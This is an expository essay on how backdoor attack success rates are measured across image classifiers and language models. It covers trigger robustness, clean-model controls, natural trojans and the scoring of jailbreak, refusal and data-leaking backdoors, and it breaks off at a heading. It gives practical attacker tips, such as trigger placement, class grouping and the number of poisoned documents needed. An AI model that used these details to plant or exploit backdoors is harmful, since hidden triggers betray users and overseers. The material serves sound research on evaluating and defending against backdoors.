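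Even a strong trigger may be distorted or partly hidden when it reaches the model. Someone may wear the glasses at an angle, a hand may cover part of the sticker, or the camera may store the picture in a compressed format that loses fine detail. A bold black-and-white patch should survive compression better than a faint pattern spread over many pixels. Koffas and colleagues distinguish static backdoors, which need a trigger with very specific features and sometimes a specific position, from dynamic ones, which accept many variations. Moving the trigger should therefore disrupt a static backdoor more. Koffas and colleagues also found that larger triggers usually worked better across images, text, sound and graphs.

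The main measurements with real objects are several years old. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested face-recognition models with a range of physical triggers. Most combinations of trigger and network had attack success rates between 94 and 100 percent. One trigger reached only 58, 69 and 85 percent on the three networks, although the attacker used the same high poisoning rate throughout.

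Cropping can remove some or all of the patch in the running example. Training programs for CIFAR-10 often shift each 32×32 image at random by up to four pixels horizontally and vertically, and fill the gap with blank pixels. There are nine possible shifts along each axis, or 81 combinations. A 3×3 patch in the corner stays whole in 25 of them and disappears completely in 32. If a camera system shifted its pictures the same way before classifying them, a patch that always works when whole would have an ASR between 31 and 60 percent, depending on how much of the patch must remain to trigger the backdoor.

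During training, the same shifts would remove the patch from a poisoned truck about two times in five. The model would then train on an ordinary truck labeled "bird" and learn nothing about the patch. An attacker can avoid this by placing the patch a few pixels from the edge. ImageNet training commonly crops images much more heavily, which might partly explain why the patch did worse there, but that is only a guess.

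### A separate target for each class

A model with the bird backdoor has to learn one rule, "patch means bird". In the all-to-all attack of Gu and colleagues, the target label also depends on the image's true class. On CIFAR-10, the model might have to label a patched cat as a deer and a patched dog as a frog. It must recognise the animal before it can apply the rule. If it mistakes a cat for a dog, it outputs "frog", and the evaluator counts a miss even though the trigger worked.

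Clean accuracy therefore limits the ASR. If the model recognises a fraction a of the test images and the patch redirects a fraction r of those, the ASR is roughly a × r. Gu and colleagues could exceed 99 percent because a good classifier rarely misreads a handwritten digit. In experiments by Wang, Tian and colleagues, a clean ResNet-18 was 91.7 percent accurate on CIFAR-10. An all-to-all attack on such a model could hardly score higher, even with a very strong trigger.

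Wang, Tian and colleagues used the same white square throughout and varied the number of targets. For attacks with two, five or eight targets, they randomly assigned the classes to targets.

| Number of targets | ASR, 5% of data poisoned | ASR, 0.2% of data poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4% | 87.8% |
| 2 | 89.2% | below 72% |
| 5 | 87.6% | 50.7% |
| 8 | 87.4% | below 72% |
| 10 | 86.7% | 43.8% |

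With ten targets and plenty of poisoned data, recognition errors can explain most of the shortfall. Dividing 86.7 by 91.7 gives 94.5 percent, a rough estimate of how often the patch worked on images the model recognised.

Recognition errors don't fully explain the other rows. With two targets, mistaking a cat for a dog does no harm if both animals have the same target. Under a random split, about half of all confusions should be harmless, so recognition errors should lower the ASR by about 4 points, but it fell by 8. They explain even less at the low poisoning rate, because clean accuracy hardly changed. The main problem there is probably a lack of examples, since 100 poisoned images and ten targets give the model about ten examples of each rule.

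When the researchers poisoned 0.5 percent of Tiny ImageNet and divided the poisoned samples among 20 to 200 targets, the model did not learn the backdoor at all.

If recognition is the obstacle, an attacker can make it easier by giving similar classes the same target, so that confusing them doesn't change the target. Wang, Tian and colleagues did this by training their own model on clean data and grouping the classes whose images it represented similarly. They also chose a target for each group that was as different from the group as possible. On CIFAR-100 with ten targets, this raised the ASR by an average of 25.8 points over random assignment. With 100 targets, the classes can't be grouped, and the gain was 5.7 points.

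In separate tests of the two steps on CIFAR-100 with 20 targets, random grouping lowered the attack success rate by 23.8 points, while choosing targets at random lowered it by less than 1 point. With 100 targets, choosing targets at random lowered it by 7.1 points.

The preference for distant targets seems to conflict with the toy model, in which a cat should be easier to push towards "dog" than towards "truck" because its margin over "dog" is smaller. Wang, Tian and colleagues argue that when the source and target share many features, those features interfere with each other while the model learns the rule. In the toy model's terms, a nearby target has a smaller margin but also receives a smaller push. Their direct evidence is a moderate correlation of 0.42 between distance and ASR across random assignments of targets on CIFAR-10, which they describe as not statistically significant.

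The kind of trigger also matters, because a pattern blended over the whole image can obscure the features the model needs to recognise the class. In the extended version, patches reached a success rate of about 90 percent in an attack with five targets, while blended patterns stayed below 80 percent at the same poisoning rate.

### Triggers meant for only some inputs

Some backdoors, like the selective attack of Tang and colleagues, are designed to miss some triggered inputs. Koffas and colleagues call such a backdoor class-specific and point out that the model has to recognise both the trigger and the source class.

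An attack called Lotus is even more selective, because its trigger works only on particular subsets of the source class. If a perfect attack of this kind covered a quarter of one class in a ten-class problem, it would score 1/36, or 2.8 percent, when tested on all nine non-target classes. The long-tailed study left Lotus out of its main comparison because of this selectivity, since the study's own attacks should work on any input.

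These misses don't indicate a weak backdoor if they occur on inputs that the attacker did not intend the trigger to redirect. An evaluator can check this by reporting separate rates for the inputs that the trigger should redirect and for the rest.

### Stopping at a chosen rate

An attacker or evaluator who controls the training can measure the ASR after every pass through the data and stop once it reaches a target such as 90 percent, in which case the shortfall from 100 percent reflects the decision to stop. In the toy model, a rate of 90 percent corresponds to a push of about 8.6, and more training might have raised both.

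An evaluator might stop training early to save computing time or to produce models with similarly strong backdoors. If her 200 models all have attack success rates between 90 and 92 percent, that narrow range results from her stopping rule and is little evidence of how strong the attack could become.

Stopping at a threshold also makes the measured rate slightly too high. Suppose the threshold is 95 percent and the attacker tests 300 triggered images at each check. A model with a true rate of 94 percent will pass a single check by luck more than a quarter of the time, and each further check gives it another chance. Measuring the final model on new images corrects this.

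An attacker may also accept a lower rate to make the backdoor harder to detect. *SpecGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors in language models while they run, notes that a triggered query looks like a clean one when the backdoor stays inactive, which matters most for backdoors that activate only some of the time.

### Misses that come from the measurement

The causes so far lie in the model, the trigger or the attacker's plan. The evaluator's rules can also lower the ASR of a backdoor that did what the attacker wanted.

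Some misses come from a confidence threshold, which counts the attacker's intended answer as a miss if the model's confidence is too low. *DeepBaR* (2024), which plants backdoors by causing faults in the computation during training, reports separate rates for all successes, those above the threshold and those below it. Readers can then tell whether the trigger failed or produced the intended answer with low confidence.

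Errors in the test set's labels can also lower the measured success rate when each class has its own target. Suppose a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog". The model correctly outputs "deer", the target for cats, but the evaluator expects "frog", the target for dogs, and records a miss. If "bird" were the only target, the mistake would make no difference, because the evaluator would expect "bird" either way. With 1 percent of the labels wrong, an otherwise perfect attack with a separate target for every class would score 99 percent. The same errors lower clean accuracy, so the model may be slightly better at both tasks than its scores indicate.

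### What a miss means for risk

A repaired model with an ASR of 5 percent may sound safe, but an attacker who wants to get through a door needs only one success. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is

1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64

or 64 percent. With 50 attempts it's 92 percent.

The calculation depends heavily on independence. With a deterministic image classifier, repeats of one photograph leave the chance at 5 percent.

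Live cameras fall in between. Suppose the trigger never works for nine people in ten, and works on half of the frames for the tenth. The average ASR is again 5 percent, but with 20 frames of a randomly chosen person, the attack has a 10 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and more frames barely improve it. To estimate the risk from repeated attempts, an evaluator would have to test several pictures of each person and report how many people got through at least once.

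Attackers don't have to pick their inputs at random. In the toy model, a push of 6 redirects only half of the images, but it redirects every image with a margin below 6. An attacker with a copy of the model could test many photographs in private and use one that works on the real system. Without a copy, they could still choose a picture that shows its class poorly, such as a truck in fog. The ASR on random test images understates the danger from such an attacker.

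Failed attempts have a cost, however. Koffas and colleagues point out that attackers want to interact with the model as little as possible in order to stay hidden. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and q the chance that somebody notices a failed one. If attempts are independent and the attacker continues until one of these things happens, the chance of succeeding first is

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × q)

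With p at 5 percent and q at 10 percent, this gives 34 percent. With p at 97 percent and the same q, it gives 99.7 percent. A guard who notices only one failure in ten therefore makes a weak backdoor much less useful but barely affects a strong one.

A backdoor with a lower ASR before any repair can also be more durable. Wang, Tian and colleagues applied six defences to their CIFAR-10 models. Every defence cut the average ASR of the attack with one target from 97.4 percent to 12.1 percent or less. The attack with ten targets started at 86.7 percent, and five of the six defences left it between 72.5 and 86.4 percent.

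## How much of the rate the backdoor caused

If the bird model labels a patched truck "bird", the planted rule may have caused the label. But a clean model might make the same mistake because the truck is blurred or the patch covers something that identifies it. The attack success rate counts the label as a success either way.

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* that a strong backdoor in a text classifier produces a high ASR, but other things can raise the ASR too, so a high ASR doesn't prove that the backdoor is strong. To test each attack, they trained one model on clean data and another on partly poisoned data, ran the same triggered sentences through both, and counted how often each model gave the target label.

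One task was to label sentences from film reviews, taken from the SST-2 dataset, as positive or negative. The model was BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt for classification. The triggers included a rare word inserted into the sentence, a paraphrase into a particular grammatical structure (a syntactic trigger), and a rewrite in a style such as that of the Bible or Shakespeare (a style trigger).

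| Trigger (SST-2, BERT) | ASR, backdoored model | Same inputs, clean model |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% | 8.92% |
| Syntactic structure | 98.18% | 25.46% |
| Bible style | 94.70% | 79.98% |
| Shakespeare style | 91.24% | 85.03% |

All four attacks appear to work very well if you look only at the middle column. The clean model gave the target label to 8.92 percent of the inputs with the rare word. A classifier that is right nine times in ten would make about that many mistakes anyway, so the word itself probably had little effect. But the clean model also gave the target label to four in five of the Bible-style sentences, even though it had no backdoor.

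The problem depends on the task and the model as well as the trigger. An unpoisoned LSTM, an older type of network, gave the target label to 47.59 percent of SST-2 sentences with the syntactic trigger. An unpoisoned BERT did so for only 3.76 percent of a set of offensive social-media posts and 6.02 percent of AG News stories, while the backdoored models scored above 94 percent on both.

### Why a clean model gives the target label

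Shen and colleagues offer two explanations. Automatic rewriting can produce text unlike anything in the training data, and classifiers make more mistakes on such text. Rewriting can also change what a sentence means. If it turns a negative review into praise and the target label is "positive", the model's label is correct, but the evaluator records a successful attack.

To check the first explanation, they used a language model to measure how improbable each sentence rewritten as poetry was, and classed 21.1 percent of them as unlike the training data. For the second, they used an automatic method to find sentences that might have the wrong label, then read them. They print four examples, including "this is the great work of polanski", but don't report how many there were.

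These explanations leave much of the rate unexplained. The clean BERT gave the target label to 79.45 percent of the poetry-style sentences. Even if it gave that label to every unfamiliar sentence and misclassified the others at its usual rate of 8.92 percent, the total would be only about 28 percent. Rewriting would have to reverse the sentiment of roughly half the sentences to account for the rest, unless the test for unfamiliar text missed a great many.

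The AG News results are stranger. The dataset has four topics, and rewriting a sports story in the style of the Bible shouldn't make a model classify it as business news. Yet the clean BERT assigned the target topic to 83.27 percent of the Bible-style stories. For confusion to explain that rate, the model would have to choose that one topic nearly every time, and Shen and colleagues don't show whether it did. Their four example sentences also include both "positive" and "negative" as the target, which a single attack with one target couldn't produce. Perhaps the clean and backdoored models were not scored the same way in the style tests. The figures near 80 percent need an independent rerun before anyone relies on their exact size, but this doubt doesn't extend to the rare-word and syntactic results.

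An evaluator can check directly whether the trigger changed a sentence's meaning. Yan and colleagues assessed their poisoned text for "label consistency", that is, whether the original label still fits after the trigger is added. Removing the sentences that fail this check before computing the ASR would leave only those for which the target label is wrong.

### Subtracting the clean rate

Shen and colleagues propose a measure called the attack success rate difference:

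ASRD = |p − c|

ASRD is |p − c|, where p is the ASR of the backdoored model and c is the rate at which a clean model gives the target label on the same triggered inputs. It is 91.1 percentage points for the rare word, 72.7 for the syntactic trigger and 14.7 for the Bible style. The absolute value is awkward because ASRD would rise again if a repaired model gave the target label less often than a clean one, as if some of the backdoor had returned. A signed difference avoids this.

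It's tempting to read 14.7 points as the share of inputs on which the backdoor made the difference, but that is only the minimum. Every triggered input belongs to one of four groups: it gets the target label from both models, from neither, only from the backdoored model (share b), or only from the clean one (share d). Inputs that succeed on both models count towards both p and c, so they cancel in the subtraction, leaving

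b = p − c + d

Since d can't be negative, b is at least p − c. It also can't exceed p, the share that succeeds on the backdoored model, or 1 − c, the share that fails on the clean one. For the Bible style, b therefore lies between 14.7 and 20.0 percent.

| Trigger and task (BERT) | Succeed only on the backdoored model | As a share of inputs that fail on the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word, SST-2 | 91.1% | 100% |
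| Syntactic structure, SST-2 | 72.7–74.5% | 98–100% |
| Bible style, SST-2 | 14.7–20.0% | 74–100% |
| Song-lyric style, hate speech | 0.2–9.3% | 2–100% |

The last column shows that ASRD does not measure a backdoor's strength alone. The Bible-style backdoor redirected at least 74 percent of the inputs that a clean model got right, so the model had learned the trigger fairly well. Its ASRD is low mainly because the clean model got so few inputs right that even a perfect backdoor would have scored only 20.0.

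In the hate-speech test, the two models gave the target label at almost the same rate, 90.93 and 90.75 percent. Shen and colleagues concluded from differences of about 1 point on this dataset that the style attack doesn't count as a backdoor attack there. Such small differences aren't enough to support that conclusion. The backdoor may have done nothing, or it may have redirected nearly every input that the clean model labeled correctly, while the backdoored model stopped giving the target label to some inputs that the clean model had mislabeled.

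A low ASRD also doesn't mean the model is safe. If Bible-style text misleads a clean classifier four times in five, an attacker can use it without poisoning the model. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing such a method with adversarial attacks, which search for inputs that mislead a model nobody has tampered with.

The clean rate also matters when judging repairs. A repair that removed the Bible-style backdoor perfectly, and did nothing else, should still leave an ASR of about 80 percent, which someone who expected zero would call a failure. Shen and colleagues therefore scored their own defence by ASRD. The defence shuffles the words of training sentences and blends pairs of examples to break up any style or structure that a model could learn as a trigger. It cut BERT's ASRD for the syntactic trigger on SST-2 from 72.7 to 17.7 points.

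They compare it with ONION, an existing defence that deletes words that make a sentence unnatural. ONION's scores against the syntactic trigger match the undefended ones to the second decimal place on all three datasets. Either ONION had no effect on the attack, or the table repeats the undefended figures.

### Counting the same inputs twice

An evaluator who keeps the answers of both models to each input doesn't need bounds. Suppose 1,000 Bible-style sentences give these counts, chosen to match the published rates closely:

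| | Target label from clean model | Other label from clean model |
|---|---|---|
| Target label from backdoored model | 780 | 167 |
| Other label from backdoored model | 20 | 33 |

The attack succeeds on 947 sentences with the backdoored model and 800 with the clean one, a difference of 14.7 points. But on 167 sentences, or 16.7 percent, it succeeds only with the backdoored model. Calculating this requires no extra model runs, since the evaluator already has to run both models on every sentence.

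Even these 167 may not all be due to the backdoor. Two clean models trained from different random starting weights also disagree on some inputs. If a second clean model gave the target label to 25 sentences that the first labeled differently, a similar number of the 167 could come from retraining alone. Shen and colleagues report no variation between training runs, so readers can learn very little from a difference of 0.2 points.

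Part of the difference between the poisoned model and the clean model could come from exposure to the style rather than from the backdoor, because only the poisoned model was trained on Bible-style text. To separate the two effects, an evaluator could train a third model on the same rewritten sentences with their correct labels. Its training data would include the style but would not link it to the target label.

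### Controls in recent papers

A full comparison has four cells, and the ASR fills only one of them.

| | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | Ordinary mistakes | What the trigger does by itself |
| Backdoored model | Any general drift towards the target | The ASR |

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) studies backdoors hidden in the template that formats a conversation for a language model. Judging by its configuration codes, it appears to test all four combinations of backdoor and trigger, with each either present or absent. ASR was near zero in the three benign configurations and often approached 100 percent in the triggered one.

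A more common control is to run the backdoored model with and without the trigger. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026) gives a model the same harmful requests both ways and reports the share of harmful answers without the trigger as "Clean ASR" and with it as "Trigger ASR". "Clean" here refers to the prompt, not the model. This control can show whether a model has become less safe in general. In one test in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a poisoned model produced the target behaviour on 89 percent of harmful prompts with the trigger and on 18 percent without it. The paper attributes the 18 percent to the model's own willingness to comply. In the other settings, the rate without the trigger was 4 percent or less.

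Testing a backdoored model with and without the trigger doesn't show how the trigger would affect a clean model. In the Bible-style attack, a classifier that is about 90 percent accurate should give the target label to roughly 10 percent of ordinary sentences from the other class. The backdoored model gave it to 94.7 percent of the sentences rewritten in biblical style. That is a difference of about 85 points, but the backdoored model's rate on the rewritten sentences was only 14.7 points higher than a clean model's.

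Testing a clean model with the trigger matters more for some triggers than for others. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), the phrase "Quartz ledger:" makes a model agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggests. The paper reports each model's ASR, which is close to 100 percent for a working backdoor, and its clean accuracy, which is about 88 percent. The model can therefore follow the wrong suggestion at most about 12 percent of the time without the phrase. A clean model would probably ignore the phrase because it has nothing to do with the questions, so leaving out that test loses little.

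An emotional tone can change both the meaning of a text and how closely it resembles a classifier's training data. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) uses an emotional tone as its trigger and measures clean accuracy and ASR. Neither figure shows how a clean model labels emotionally rewritten text.

*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) excludes inputs that the backdoored model gets wrong without the trigger. This removes ordinary mistakes but not the problem that Shen and colleagues describe, since rewriting a sentence can cause a mistake even if the model got the original right.

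Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled*, did test a clean model, and their attack shows why the test was necessary. They poisoned models that write captions for photographs. The trigger is a small picture in the corner, and the backdoored model describes that picture instead of the photograph around it. Lin and colleagues report from their test that a clean model may also recognise the small picture and describe it. They therefore made disguised triggers that a person can't recognise as the picture but that produce similar features inside an image-processing network. They count a trigger as stealthy only if, among other conditions, it fails on a clean model.

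### Wrong keys and near misses

An evaluator can also keep the backdoored model and change the trigger. If any pair of glasses disturbed a face-recognition system enough to produce the target name, the wrong glasses would work as well as the right ones. Chen and colleagues found that the wrong trigger had a success rate of 0 percent in every experiment. They tested patterns blended over the whole image, glasses added digitally and photographs of people wearing real glasses, and they also tested a second network whose early layers had been trained only on clean data.

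Their task made a perfect result easier to get. The model had 1,283 people to choose from, so a mistake would seldom produce the target by accident, whereas in a task with two labels any mistake on a non-target input produces the target. The result also covers only the wrong keys they tried. A slightly altered copy of the right glasses would be a harder test than a different pair.

Phrases that resemble the trigger can often activate a language model's backdoor too. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) trained a model with the trigger "James Bond" and then tested variations of it. Each word had some effect alone. Reversing the order reduced the ASR significantly, and replacing "James" with "Jim" or "Bond" with "Bind" gave a lower but still notable rate, so the model had learned something broader than the exact trigger phrase.

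Attackers can train a model to ignore incomplete triggers. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes an attack called SOS, whose trigger is several words that must all be present. To do this, the attacker also trains the model on sentences that contain all but one of the words and keep their correct labels.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) turn the idea into a standard measure called near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs with a similar but different trigger on which the model behaves normally. In one experiment, they continued training a language model with 6.9 billion parameters so that it switched from English to German after the trigger. In another, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained the trigger. Near-trigger accuracy stayed high in both.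 For every poisoned request in the second experiment, the training data also included a harmful request without the trigger, answered with a refusal, which may have helped the model learn to obey only when the trigger was present.

Backdoors can also activate falsely on ordinary text. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested backdoors that make an AI agent send private data to an attacker, using 5,000 general queries for each setting. With one-word triggers, the backdoors activated on 40 to 60 queries (0.8 to 1.2 percent). With triggers of four or five words, they activated on about five (0.1 percent). The longer triggers also had a higher ASR.

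A phrase that resembles the trigger, such as "Jim Bond" in place of "James Bond", needs its own test on a clean model. If it produces the target only on the poisoned model, the poisoning caused that success too, and the result isn't evidence against a backdoor. If it produces the target on both models, the likely cause is the wording or the disturbance to the input.

### Weaknesses nobody planted

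A clean model may also have triggers. During ordinary training it can learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that an attacker could later exploit. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans", although in part of their report they prefer "natural vulnerabilities" because "trojan" implies intent.

In one study, the TrojAI evaluators looked for such weaknesses by picking out clean models that the detectors of at least half the competing teams had wrongly judged to be backdoored. In nine of the first twelve rounds of the competition, these models made up 4 to 14 percent of all clean models. They tended to have had more adversarial training, in which a model trains on images altered to mislead it, and in some rounds many of them shared one source of training data. In round 5, half of the 36 misjudged models were trained on the same set of grocery reviews.

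This method finds models that confuse detectors, but those models may have no exploitable weakness. The detector might instead just perform poorly on grocery reviews. Reese and colleagues say more work is needed to determine whether the suspect models have real vulnerabilities.

A second study tested for them directly, using traffic-sign classifiers from round 11. For each model, the evaluators optimised the pixels of a patch until the model consistently misclassified the sign. They repeated this five times from different random starting points and varied the patch's size and position. Some of the planted triggers in this round were filters over the whole image, and others were polygons on the sign. The evaluators modelled their patches on the polygons, and the closest match was a patch covering 5 to 15 percent of the sign's area.

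On some backdoored models, these small patches had success rates above 80 percent, but many of them reproduced the planted trigger. Among the successful patches for classes that had a planted trigger, 73 percent made the model give the sign the same label as the trigger did, and most looked similar to the trigger. After the evaluators removed the patches that overlapped with a planted trigger, clean and backdoored models were about equally vulnerable. None of the remaining small patches appears to have exceeded 80 percent, while the planted triggers had a 100 percent success rate in almost every case.

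Larger patches did better on clean models too, probably because a big enough patch acts as the main sign in the picture. Success also depended on what the patch showed. Small patches showing random noise or an unfamiliar sign almost always had a success rate below 10 percent. Plain black patches sometimes did better, but optimised ones were consistently the strongest.

Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack, and that natural vulnerabilities don't seem to have distorted the competition's scores. By contrast, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) concludes that natural backdoors are widespread in clean models and as dangerous as injected ones. The disagreement may come partly from what each group searched for. The TrojAI study concentrated on patches that resembled its own polygon triggers and chose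 a random class to attack for each one, whereas an attacker could search every class and use any shape. Many of the TrojAI models had also had some adversarial training, and the 2022 paper names model hardening as a promising defence against natural backdoors.

The clean rate c used in ASRD can miss a natural vulnerability. It measures how well one fixed trigger, chosen by the attacker, works on a clean model, while the patch experiments involved a search for the most effective trigger on each model. A classifier could therefore be unaffected by the black-and-white corner patch, giving c close to zero, and still be seriously vulnerable to another patch.

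Some weaknesses involve no added object. The TrojAI evaluators trained a classifier on satellite photographs and looked for conditions, such as cloud cover or time of day, that changed its error rate. For military facilities, the error rate on photographs taken between 8 and 9 in the morning differed from the rate at other times by far more than chance would normally produce. But the evaluators had tried many time windows and reported the most extreme, which exaggerates the significance. The photographs from that hour may also show different places. Even a higher error rate wouldn't by itself amount to a trigger, since the mistakes needn't all lead to one target.

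Reese and colleagues found very little research on natural trojans in language models, and their own chapter on the subject examines planted ones. They compared a clean Gemma-2 model with one backdoored with the word "thick" and another with "seriously". Each backdoored model paid more attention to its own trigger word than the other two models did. The test used only five prompts for each word and measured attention inside the models, so it doesn't show whether an ordinary language model has triggers that nobody planted.

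## Judging success when the model writes text

A backdoor meant to make a language model refuse has worked if the model produces any refusal, and a refusal can be worded in thousands of ways. The evaluator therefore needs a rule that sorts responses into successes and failures, and the ASR depends on that rule as well as on the model.

Models that output pictures raise the same problem. *Context is the Key* (Abad, Picek and colleagues, 2024) drops ASR for these models because a picture can be slightly or badly wrong, and instead measures how much the trigger lowers the quality of the output. Researchers who study text have mostly kept ASR and chosen a rule for what counts as success, from matching one exact string to using another model to judge the output.

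### Exact strings and keywords

Exact matching works well when only one string is useful to the attacker. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), a paper on removing backdoors from language models, tests a backdoor whose target is an API key, a kind of password for software. A response counts as a success only if it contains the exact key, including capitalization. An almost correct key would be useless, so this rule doesn't miss any successful attacks.

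Exact matching can miss nearly every refusal. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained "teacher" models to respond to a trigger with a fixed one-sentence apology. The teachers refused 99 to 100 percent of triggered prompts, and exact matching agreed with a judge model to within one percentage point. They then trained "student" models to imitate the teachers' word probabilities on ordinary instructions, with no backdoor examples in the data. The judge found that one student refused 85.5 percent of triggered prompts, compared with 1.5 percent for the same model before this training. Exact matching gave 0.0 percent for every student because the students had learned to refuse but did not use the teacher's sentence.

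A list of keywords catches more wordings. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of backdoors in text-generating models that later papers often reuse. According to *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, the benchmark's list for refusals includes "sorry", "as an AI" and "will not". Matching on these keywords would also count "The shop will not open on Sunday" as a successful attack. The success rate without the trigger shows how often such false alarms occur on ordinary answers. They were rare for the benchmark's refusal backdoors, where that rate was between 0 and 3.5 percent.

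For a jailbreak backdoor, which is supposed to make a model answer harmful requests, the keyword rule is reversed. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) counts a response as a success if it contains none of the listed refusal phrases, so nonsense and answers to a different question also count. If a clumsy repair left a model able to write only random words, the ASR of a refusal backdoor would fall to about zero and the repair would look perfect, but the ASR of a jailbreak backdoor would rise to about 100 percent and make the same repair look like a complete failure.

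### Gibberish, German and insecure code

Some targets have a property that a program can measure whatever the exact words are. Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and added a few hundred documents in which a trigger was followed by random text. They scored the result by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text, and pᵢ is the probability a language model gives to the i-th token. A perplexity of 50 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. Fluent text has a lower perplexity than gibberish.

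Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, sampling at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised average perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough.

A rise in average perplexity shows that the backdoor works but doesn't give an ASR, because an average doesn't show how many responses were gibberish. Suppose normal continuations have a perplexity of 20 and gibberish ones 2,020. The average rises by 200 if one response in ten is gibberish, but also if every response is mildly garbled, with a perplexity of 220. Counting the responses whose perplexity exceeds a threshold would give a rate that readers could compare with other attacks.

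Their experiment with the switch from English to German does have an ASR, which came close to 100 percent. They chose this target partly because the measure hardly depends on how capable the model is. A harmfulness score may be higher for a better model just because its harmful answers are more useful.

Code with planted flaws, like that of the "sleeper agents" mentioned earlier, is harder to score. Running the code often won't reveal a flaw, since an insecure program usually works. An evaluator could scan for one known flaw, such as a database query that includes a visitor's text without checking it, but would miss every other flaw. A reviewer, human or model, could look for any kind of flaw but would make more mistakes.

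Models also write insecure code by accident, and less capable models probably do so more often, so the evaluator needs to measure the rate of insecure code without the trigger too.

### Deciding whether a request was answered

Evaluators usually can't score responses to harmful requests by checking for a string or computing a statistic, so they have a person or, more often, another language model judge them. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GPT-4o classified each response as compliance or refusal. A model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96 percent of requests containing the trigger and refused all requests without it.

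The researchers call that second result a clean accuracy of 100 percent, but it only covers harmful requests. A model can therefore have perfect clean accuracy and still refuse many harmless requests. When they asked the model 100 harmless questions that sound dangerous, it refused 39 percent of them, compared with 29 percent for a model fine-tuned without poison and 6 percent for the original.

A yes-or-no verdict also hides partial compliance. A model may give the first two steps and then stop, or answer too vaguely to be useful. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* partly addresses this by reporting the shares of harmful responses and refusals separately, since a response can be neither.

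In one attack that Li and colleagues tested, the attacker puts worked examples in the prompt. These examples contain the trigger and an extra step that multiplies the correct answer to a sum by 2.1. The researchers report how often the extra step appeared in the response and how often the final answer was the one the attacker wanted.

| Model (GSM8K, school mathematics) | Correct answers without the attack | Extra step appeared | Attacker's exact answer |
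|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 21.2% | 82.5% | 8.6% |
| Llama-2 70B | 50.0% | 94.7% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3 8B | 51.9% | 96.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama-3 70B | 88.5% | 99.2% | 84.4% |

The model has to solve the problem before it can reach the attacker's answer. Multiplying the first two columns gives 17, 47, 50 and 88 percent, so the models' mathematical ability explains most of the differences in the last column. Li and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more vulnerable to this attack. That is true for an attacker who needs the exact answer, but the trigger had a strong effect on all four models.

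The evaluator must also decide which responses count toward the rate. *ToxScreen* (2026), which tests methods for detecting poisoned models, includes backdoors that make a model speak badly of a particular person or organisation. It divides the number of negative responses by the number that discuss the target. If 120 of 200 triggered responses mention the target and 90 of those are negative, the rate is 75 percent, although only 45 percent of all prompts produced the attack. The narrower count prevents a generally negative tone from raising the score, but a reader who wants to know the risk per prompt needs both figures. *ToxScreen* also applies one fixed judge for each type of backdoor in the same way to responses with and without the trigger.

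### Rates with and without the trigger

Li and colleagues planted several kinds of backdoor in the same models, which makes the targets easier to compare. In the tests below, the trigger is the invented word "BadMagic" at a random place in the prompt. The researchers describe test sets of 200 ordinary instructions for refusals and insults and 120 harmful requests for jailbreaks, but don't state the sampling temperature. Each cell gives the rate without the trigger, then with it.

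| Model | Refuses | Insults the user | Answers harmful request | Same requests, model without a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.5 → 94.5% | 3.4 → 65.0% | 35.4 → 87.9% | 21.1 → 26.3% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.5 → 91.5% | 1.1 → 74.5% | 9.1 → 90.9% | 10.5 → 15.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0 → 91.6% | 4.1 → 85.3% | 36.7 → 86.9% | 34.1 → 31.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.1 → 92.1% | 2.1 → 92.3% | 57.9 → 89.8% | 84.5 → 83.2% |

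The refusal figures are easy to interpret because these models almost never refuse an ordinary instruction, but the jailbreak figures are harder. Mistral-7B answered 83.2 percent of the harmful requests before poisoning, so a rate of 89.8 percent with the trigger afterward is weak evidence of the backdoor's effect. The rate without the trigger fell from 84.5 to 57.9 percent after poisoning, probably because the training data also contained harmful requests with safe answers. Much of the contrast between triggered and untriggered requests on this model seems to come from the model becoming safer without the trigger.

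The number of prompts in the jailbreak tests is also uncertain. No whole number of successes out of 120 gives 87.88 percent, but 87 out of 99 does. The figures for the unmodified Llama-2-7B, 21.05 and 26.32 percent, match 4 and 5 out of 19. The test could also have had a multiple of 19 prompts, but if it had 19, the two figures differ by one response.

### Why a working text backdoor misses

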